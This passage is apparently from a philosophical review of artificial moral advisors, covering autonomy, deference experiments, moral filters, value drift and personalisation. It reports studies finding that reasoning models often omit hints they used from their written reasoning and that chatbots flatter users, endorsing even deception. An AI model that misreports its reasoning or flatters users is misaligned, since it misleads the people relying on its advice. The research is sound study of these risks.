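Giubilini and Savulescu cite research that supports another reply. Many psychologists think people reach most moral judgments by quick intuition and make up the reasons afterwards. If so, critics who demand full transparency from an AMA are holding it to a standard that people do not meet. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks autonomous people must be able to state all their reasons, but a weaker answer to Howell. He accepts that most people can say little about why needless suffering is bad, but their intuition belongs to a character that also includes sympathy and a wish to help, which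 do not come with a machine's unexplained verdict.

The reasons a language model gives for its advice may not be the ones that led to it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The questions were not moral dilemmas, and both models are now old, but a moral advisor built on a language model could have the same fault.

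How much it matters where an artificial moral advisor (AMA) got its reasons depends on how people use them. If an AMA points out that a restaurant buys from intensive farms, a diner can check the fact and decide whether she cares, and it makes no difference how the software arrived at it. But if a rival restaurant had paid the developer to have the AMA point this out, the reason would still be true, but the diner wouldn't know why she was being shown it.

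### An experiment on deference

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether people who follow a language model's moral advice are persuaded by its reasons. Krügel and colleagues had already found in 2023 that ready-made ChatGPT advice shifted people's answers to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. The new experiments used everyday dilemmas, such as one in which someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online.

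In the first experiment, 189 people in Britain read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. People who got selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who got altruistic advice. Labelling the advice as ChatGPT's or a philosopher's made no detectable difference to its influence, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

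In the second study, 490 people first tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to give some of them useless answers. For example, it recommended interpretive dance and potted plants to one person who asked about lazy teammates. On a scale from −50 to 50, the group that got useless answers rated the advice −33 on average, while the group that got sensible answers rated it 38. Yet when AdviceAI then advised both groups on a moral dilemma, the researchers detected no difference in how much it influenced them.

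In the third experiment, all 663 participants got selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price. The advice without reasons was padded with a neutral summary of the dilemma. It moved answers about 7 points in the selfish direction, and adding good reasons did not move them significantly further. Advice with absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice if it seems good enough, and stop when they notice something clearly wrong with it.

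The evidence suggests that participants deferred to the advice, but there is another possible explanation. They understood the appeal of an extra $100 without being told, so a bare recommendation may have prompted them to reconsider reasons they already had, which would count as reflection. They also had nothing at stake, and their average answer stayed on the altruistic side whether the advice came with good reasons or none. In 2026 Krügel and colleagues likewise found that a short justification did not make advice more persuasive, in a study using a single dilemma about sacrificing someone. Unlike an AMA's advice, none of this advice drew on the participants' own values. Still, the results give designers reason to doubt that displaying principles and weights will be enough to make users think about them.

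### Handing moral judgments to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Claude was weakening its users' control over their own lives. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used language models to screen and classify 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for risks that users would form false beliefs, delegate their moral judgments, or delegate actions that should express their values.

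Users systematically left moral judgments to Claude, the severe form of delegation, in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Personal topics carried more risk, with about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showing at least one of the three risks at a moderate or severe level. Users who delegated moral judgments typically asked questions such as "am I wrong", and Claude passed judgment on people in their lives, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users rarely objected. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks got more approval than average.

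These figures measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself, and they found no confirmed case of a user adopting a moral judgment that conflicted with their own values. They could have detected such a case only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, which people rarely have reason to do. They did find people who sent messages Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". So the evidence that some people hand over moral judgments is stronger than the evidence that they end up with judgments they would disown.

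A few users depended on Claude for almost everything, down to whether to shower or eat first. Giubilini and Savulescu stress that users can always disregard the AMA, but this freedom means little to someone who feels unable to decide without it. Liu and colleagues add that dependence could also have a moral cause, since an advisor that is always available could lead people to think it wrong to act without consulting it.

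### Who controls the advisor

Giubilini and Savulescu would use sensors to warn users of low blood sugar, and these sensors could also track users' emotions. The emotion tracking is modeled on a system for elderly people, in which software in their clothes detects fear and turns on a light or calls for help. The AMA could also provide "psychologically engaging cues" to bring about the emotions it recommends.

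A warning that users have asked for gives them more control over their decisions. But if the AMA also became the "persuader" that Giubilini and Savulescu envisage, it would detect when its users were frightened or tired and could time its persuasion to those moments. Whoever controlled it could use the same abilities for their own ends.

Liu and colleagues expect that only governments and large corporations could afford to build a general AMA. Companies might compete for users' attention as social media platforms do, and a state could use an AMA to keep its citizens' moral judgments in line with an approved profile. Running iSAGE on the user's own device would keep personal data away from the developer, but someone else would still have trained the underlying model. Avoiding such tools also has a drawback. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma in which people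 either become overwhelmed by complex decisions or let outsiders arrange their choices for them.

*Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (Queloz, 2025) puts power first. It draws on Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which holds that a liberal society should prevent the worst abuses before it pursues the greatest good. For personalised advisors, the abuse to prevent is domination, which political philosophers usually define as being subject to someone's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. Queloz also worries that such advisors would turn injustices into personal challenges. For instance, an underpaid worker might get help with budgeting and resilience when the problem is the wage.

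He proposes three political constraints. Preventing domination should take priority over helping people realise their aspirations. The public should be able to contest the norms on which advisors operate. And designers should recognise that some civic burdens cannot be tailored to the individual.

Queloz objects to Lang's proposal that advisor and user should reason together, on the grounds that they would not be equals. In a dispute about what the user really values, the advisor could always reply that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", and few people could answer that from memory.

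Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, answers that overwhelming evidence should be hard to resist. If 30 friends and relatives told the user the same thing, or she read it in her own journal, she ought to take it seriously. But the friends are separate witnesses whom no single company controls, while an advisor could select the 132 occasions from thousands. The record also shows only what she used to feel, which, as with Howell's amnesiac, does not settle what she should value now.

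Lang says that a properly personalised advisor would take in information only from its user. Third parties could influence it only through its basic commitments, such as its logic, standards of evidence and theory of how values change, which developers could disclose. He admits that making companies or states comply, and checking that they had, is a separate and difficult problem. For Queloz's argument, however, that is the main problem. If domination is the power to interfere, a design that rules out interference protects users only as long as they can be sure that nobody can change it.

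Lang accepts that preventing domination should come first and, with some reservations about democratic control, that the public should be able to contest the norms. He rejects the constraint about civic burdens, because an advisor that pressed political duties on an uninterested user would no longer be personalised. But the AMA is already not fully personalised, since its moral filters apply to all users whatever their values. Giubilini and Savulescu leave these filters to a panel of experts without saying who would appoint the panel or how users could challenge its decisions.

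## Whether advice based on a user's own values entrenches bad ones

Without its moral filters, the AMA would serve bad users as well as good ones, because it takes its criteria from the user. Critics also worry that ordinary users could become surer of their mistakes if software kept confirming them. Some doubt that people have stable values at all. If they don't, the AMA might keep basing its advice on whatever users happened to say when they set it up.

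### Moral filters

If a landlord would rather not let his flat to immigrants, an unfiltered AMA would look into his applicants' birthplaces as thoroughly as it looks into hens for the egg buyer. Its disinterestedness would not prevent this, because it stops being disinterested whenever the user instructs it to favour someone. Giubilini and Savulescu propose filters to stop such uses. The AMA would accept as wide a range of values as possible but would refuse, for example, to advise on killing or stealing.

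Giubilini and Savulescu argue that designers who let users define what is moral can still have grounds for refusing some definitions. Even relativism, the view that moral truth depends on a culture or group, does not make all moralities equally good, and the relativists Gilbert Harman and David Wong both allow that some moral systems are better than others. Societies also restrain people without settling such questions. Western countries enforce tolerance and the protection of life even against those who reject them, because people have to live together, and the filters would do the same.

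This is a reasonable defence of having some filters, but filters modelled on the basic rules of a liberal society would let most bad values through. They would probably stop the landlord, but they would not stop a man who despises his wife and wants advice on winning arguments with her. Lang finds the same problem with a filter he considers, which would exclude values that fall well outside present-day debate. It would stop a eugenicist who favours forced sterilisation, but not a teenager whose ambition to be an online influencer makes her vainer and more materialistic.

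Liu and colleagues object that any set of filters favours some moral principles over others, and that there is no consensus about which to favour. Designers could start from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but they would soon need exceptions. For example, a filter against violence would wrongly discourage someone who could tackle an armed attacker, and one against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses.

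Giubilini and Savulescu reply that exceptions are rare. Stealing may be right if it saves someone from starvation, but a user who knows that the AMA cannot advise on theft is no worse off than a person without an AMA. This reply works for theft and killing but less well for discrimination, because the AMA would routinely handle questions about whom to buy from, hire or help. People also disagree about whether buying from minority-owned shops is an exception or simply another instance of discrimination, so whoever writes the filter has to take a side on whether it counts as a remedy.

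### Whether filtered advice is still the user's own

Suppose the AMA excludes the applicants' birthplaces, tells the landlord so, and ranks them by income and references instead. The ranking still follows from his other values, and he knows which one was left out. If the AMA left it out without telling him and said that the top applicant best fitted his principles, it would be misleading him.

The landlord could get round this filter by asking for tenants who "share the traditions of the neighbourhood". To catch him, the software would have to check its own recommendations for discrimination as well as his stated criteria, and it would need a standard for what counts as discrimination. It would then be supplying the moral judgment itself, like the systems that Lara and Deckers call exhaustive. Filters strong enough to work would therefore leave users in charge only where the experts thought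 reasonable people could disagree. Most human advisers set similar limits, and they may be right to. But the argument that the AMA respects autonomy by applying the user's values cannot justify a filter that overrides the landlord's values.

Lang is willing to accept some misuse in exchange for a useful technology. He also hopes that an advisor that questions its users would weaken their bad values, because bad values survive self-examination less well than good ones. This may be true of prejudices that people have never thought about, but it is less likely to be true of the eugenicist, who may have spent years working out his position.

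### The utilitarian's income

Giubilini and Savulescu have another answer for users who want to be moral but have made a mistake. They expect some of the AMA's advice to seem wrong to users, and they consider this a strength because it could help people move towards reflective equilibrium, where their principles and their judgments about particular cases fit together.

A user might tell the AMA that she wants to do as much good as she can for everyone, impartially, and it might advise her to give half of her income to charity. If she had thought that giving so much was admirable but not required, her principle, her judgment and the advice no longer fit together. She might change her judgment and accept a duty to give a substantial part of her income, soften the advice and give a third, or adjust her principle. As long as she stays within her utilitarian outlook, she is seeking what philosophers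 call narrow reflective equilibrium.

She could also seek wide reflective equilibrium by weighing that outlook against others. This might lead her to "easy rescue" utilitarianism, under which people must do the most good only when the personal sacrifice is not too great, or to a mixture of utilitarian and religious principles. The AMA would store her new criteria, and its later advice would be closer to her considered judgments.

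The process gets the user to think, but several of these revisions also save her money, and it cannot show whether she has corrected her principle or excused herself from it. It would do even less for the landlord. His principles and judgments already fit together, so the advice would not surprise him or give him a reason to revise them. Checking for coherence can expose a bad value only if that value conflicts with something else the person believes.

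*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an advisor that combines several language models and follows a model of reflective equilibration. Its users would still have to take unwelcome advice seriously.

### Accepting the advice one likes

Liu and colleagues doubt that they would. People tend to accept information that suits their outlook and attack information that doesn't, a habit psychologists call motivated cognition. Researchers have found it in people's views on global warming, evolution, refugees and Brexit, and more education did not reduce it. In other studies that Liu and colleagues cite, people were more willing to act on an AI's verdict when it matched their moral and political intuitions.

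Giubilini and Savulescu write that surprising advice would "force us to reflect upon our own moral criteria". But a utilitarian user could close the app instead of reflecting. Deciding whether to follow the advice is itself a moral judgment, and the biases that the AMA is supposed to correct can affect it. Liu and colleagues fear that such selective listening would reduce the AMA to "self-reinforcing cheerleading".

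By itself, this shows only that the AMA might fail to improve people. The utilitarian who closes the app still gives as much as she did before. Her values would get worse only if advice she welcomed made her overconfident, or if her reactions changed the advice.

### How a learning advisor could drift

Liu and colleagues describe how the advice could change. Suppose the woman with the ailing father feels, a little unfairly, that her brother never does his share, and that her AMA learns from her reactions:

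1. The AMA sometimes suggests that she visit their father and sometimes that she ask her brother to go.
2. She follows the suggestions about her brother and ignores many of the others.
3. The AMA treats her choices as evidence of her values and concludes that she cares a lot about an equal division of work.
4. It gives this value more weight, and suggests more often that her brother should go.
5. She sees less advice that she dislikes, and takes the AMA's agreement as a sign that she was right about him.
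6. Her choices go back into the record, and the AMA becomes more confident in its mistake.

The problem arises at the third step, because the software cannot distinguish a choice that expresses the user's values from one that is merely convenient. Liu and colleagues think that, in the worst case, many such advisors could polarise a society by making each user's existing views more extreme.

An AMA with fixed criteria would not drift in this way. But Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that it could be linked to people with similar values and learn from their choices. If the daughter's AMA learned from other people who resented their siblings, it could pick up their bias as well as hers. A safer version would change its criteria only when she edited them.

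### Experiments with flattering chatbots

*Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that few researchers have studied how moral advisors influence people. The closest evidence on flattery therefore comes from general chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

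The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

These results support the later steps of the loop, in which agreement makes people more confident and they reward the software for it, but the results don't show that anyone's values changed. Participants became more stubborn about a particular quarrel, but the experiments did not follow them long enough to show whether they became more self-righteous in general.

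An AMA that worked as designed would be less prone to flattery than these chatbots. If a user had declared that honesty mattered to her and then lied to her sister, the AMA would apply her own standard and tell her that she had fallen short. In Anthropic's study, Claude sometimes backed down when users argued, but the AMA would not. But if her standard were loyalty to people who had been loyal to her, the AMA could approve of the lie without flattering her.

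The AMA might also have only the user's side of the story. It can check an egg producer's claims, but it has no independent source on who started a family argument, so its advice would still favour her even if it applied her values fairly. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest sharing the software with partners and close friends so that it can take their values into account. In a quarrel, this could also give the AMA the other person's version of events, if both agreed.

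### Values that change

Drift matters more if people have no true values for the software to return to, and Liu and colleagues think they have none. They argue that the AMA treats changes in what people care about between situations as a fault to correct, when people need this flexibility to respond to new circumstances. Their example is that people attend closely to harm and intention when they blame someone but mostly to motive when they praise someone, perhaps because blame serves to punish and praise to build relationships. An AMA that held its users to a single standard for both would make them more consistent but might make them worse at praising and blaming.

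Giubilini and colleagues accept much of this criticism in their iSAGE paper and say it applies to designs including the 2018 AMA, which Giubilini and Savulescu themselves proposed. They argue that letting users update their settings is not enough, because the AMA still works from fixed inputs and does not follow how a person is changing. They take a compromise view, in which a person's self is stable enough to guide their choices for a while, but those choices reshape it over the years.

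iSAGE would detect changes in a user's values, as in the case of Alex, whose new job is taking priority over her family. If she had set up an artificial moral advisor before taking the job, it would still rank family first, and she would have to follow an old ranking or ignore it. iSAGE would detect the shift and could also project how her character might change if she carried on, so that she could slow the change down.

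However, the example describes Alex's missed visits in two ways, first as a gap between her values and her conduct, and then as evidence that family has become a less dominant value for her. She may have come to care more about her career, or she may care about her family as much as ever and have a demanding employer. Her calendar would look the same in both cases, so iSAGE could mistake the effects of a bad year at work for a change in her values.

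### Lang's anchoring problem

Lang calls the general difficulty the anchoring problem. A personalised advisor can "drop anchor" and hold users to the values they started with, which may obstruct real moral growth. Or it can "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever they now say they value, in which case it may approve every lapse.

The advisor he imagines keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and gives advice meant to bring her closer to the second. Suppose a host offers her a meat dish, and the advisor reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian. She replies that she doesn't. The advisor may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making excuses because she wants the meat. Saying that she never held the value suggests a misunderstanding, and saying that she no longer holds it suggests a change, but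 someone making excuses could say either.

Lang applies this to Giubilini and Savulescu's example of a utilitarian, who may have found a good reason to reject her theory, or may have moved, against her own better judgment, from "I find this too costly" to "this theory asks too much."

His solution is joint reasoning. The advisor would ask the utilitarian what she felt when it suggested the donation, why the theory no longer seems right, and whether she has met other commitments that once seemed too demanding. Both would have to give reasons, and a sudden, large and poorly explained change would need more support than a small one. She would have to show only that her new values were now hers, not that they were good. Feeling that she had betrayed herself would suggest a lapse, while feeling estranged from the old ideal would suggest a real change. If the evidence was unclear, the advisor would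 not change its models.

These rules protect people from giving up good values too easily, but they can also protect bad ones. Lang discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong and feeling guilty about it. By Lang's tests, Huck's guilt looks like a sign of weakness, and the advisor would by default support the principle he consciously endorses. Lang therefore treats such signs as evidence, which other considerations can outweigh, and he allows that a feeling people cannot yet justify may be the beginning of a better value. Still, Huck would have to argue his way out of the morality he grew up with, which he could not have done.

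### Whether to personalise advisors at all

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) argues that language models are poorly placed to deliberate for people about what to do. The models do best where truths form a system, because they can use known truths to infer others. Truths about values are less systematic. Alex, for example, cannot deduce how much her career matters from how much her family does, so she has to play a larger part in resolving the conflict between them herself.

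Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, argues that because practical deliberation is personal, developers should prefer generalist advisors to personalised ones, which learn how a particular person settles such conflicts. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, develops her argument but adds that the disorder of values limits generalist advisors too. He objects that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". If Alex treats iSAGE's prediction as an answer, she follows a pattern drawn from her past choices instead of making the decision herself.

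A generalist advisor could set out the considerations on both sides without claiming to know which mattered more to the user. Lang replies that generic remarks about autonomy or kindness are of little use to someone deciding about a parent's care at the end of life. An advisor committed to a particular creed would also go on defending it however much its user changed. He agrees with Queloz that AI cannot relieve people of their decisions, but thinks the objection succeeds only against advisors that dictate to users. That answers part of the objection, but his own advisor would still start each conversation from a model of the user and a guess about what would bring her closer to her ideal, and she would have that guess in front of her as she deliberated.

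### Whether a record of past conduct entrenches it

The landlord may have turned immigrants away for ten years without ever telling anyone that he avoids them. A filter on stated criteria would then have nothing to block, but a system like iSAGE could infer the preference from his emails and advise him accordingly. Liu and colleagues raise a similar problem for institutions when they doubt that an advisor trained on past policing would give ethical advice about dealing with Black citizens. Designers could also filter inferred values, though they would first have to recognise the pattern as prejudice.

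The same record could also help the landlord change. People tend to remember their own behaviour favourably, and Giubilini and colleagues want iSAGE to correct for this by acting as a "moral mirror". If it showed him how many immigrants had applied and that he had rejected them all, he might be ashamed. Whether the record entrenched his prejudice would depend largely on whether the software presented it as something for him to explain or as a guide to what he should do next, and iSAGE's predictions come uncomfortably close to being such a guide.

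Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that such systems could produce self-fulfilling prophecies. Lang also worries about this when users assume the software knows them better than they know themselves. If iSAGE told Alex that family now mattered less to her and she believed it, she might stop arranging visits, and next year's calendar would seem to prove iSAGE right. Her data would also be incomplete, because it would include her trips and emails but not an evening spent missing her parents. iSAGE could reduce the danger by asking her what she wants before telling her what it infers from her calendar.
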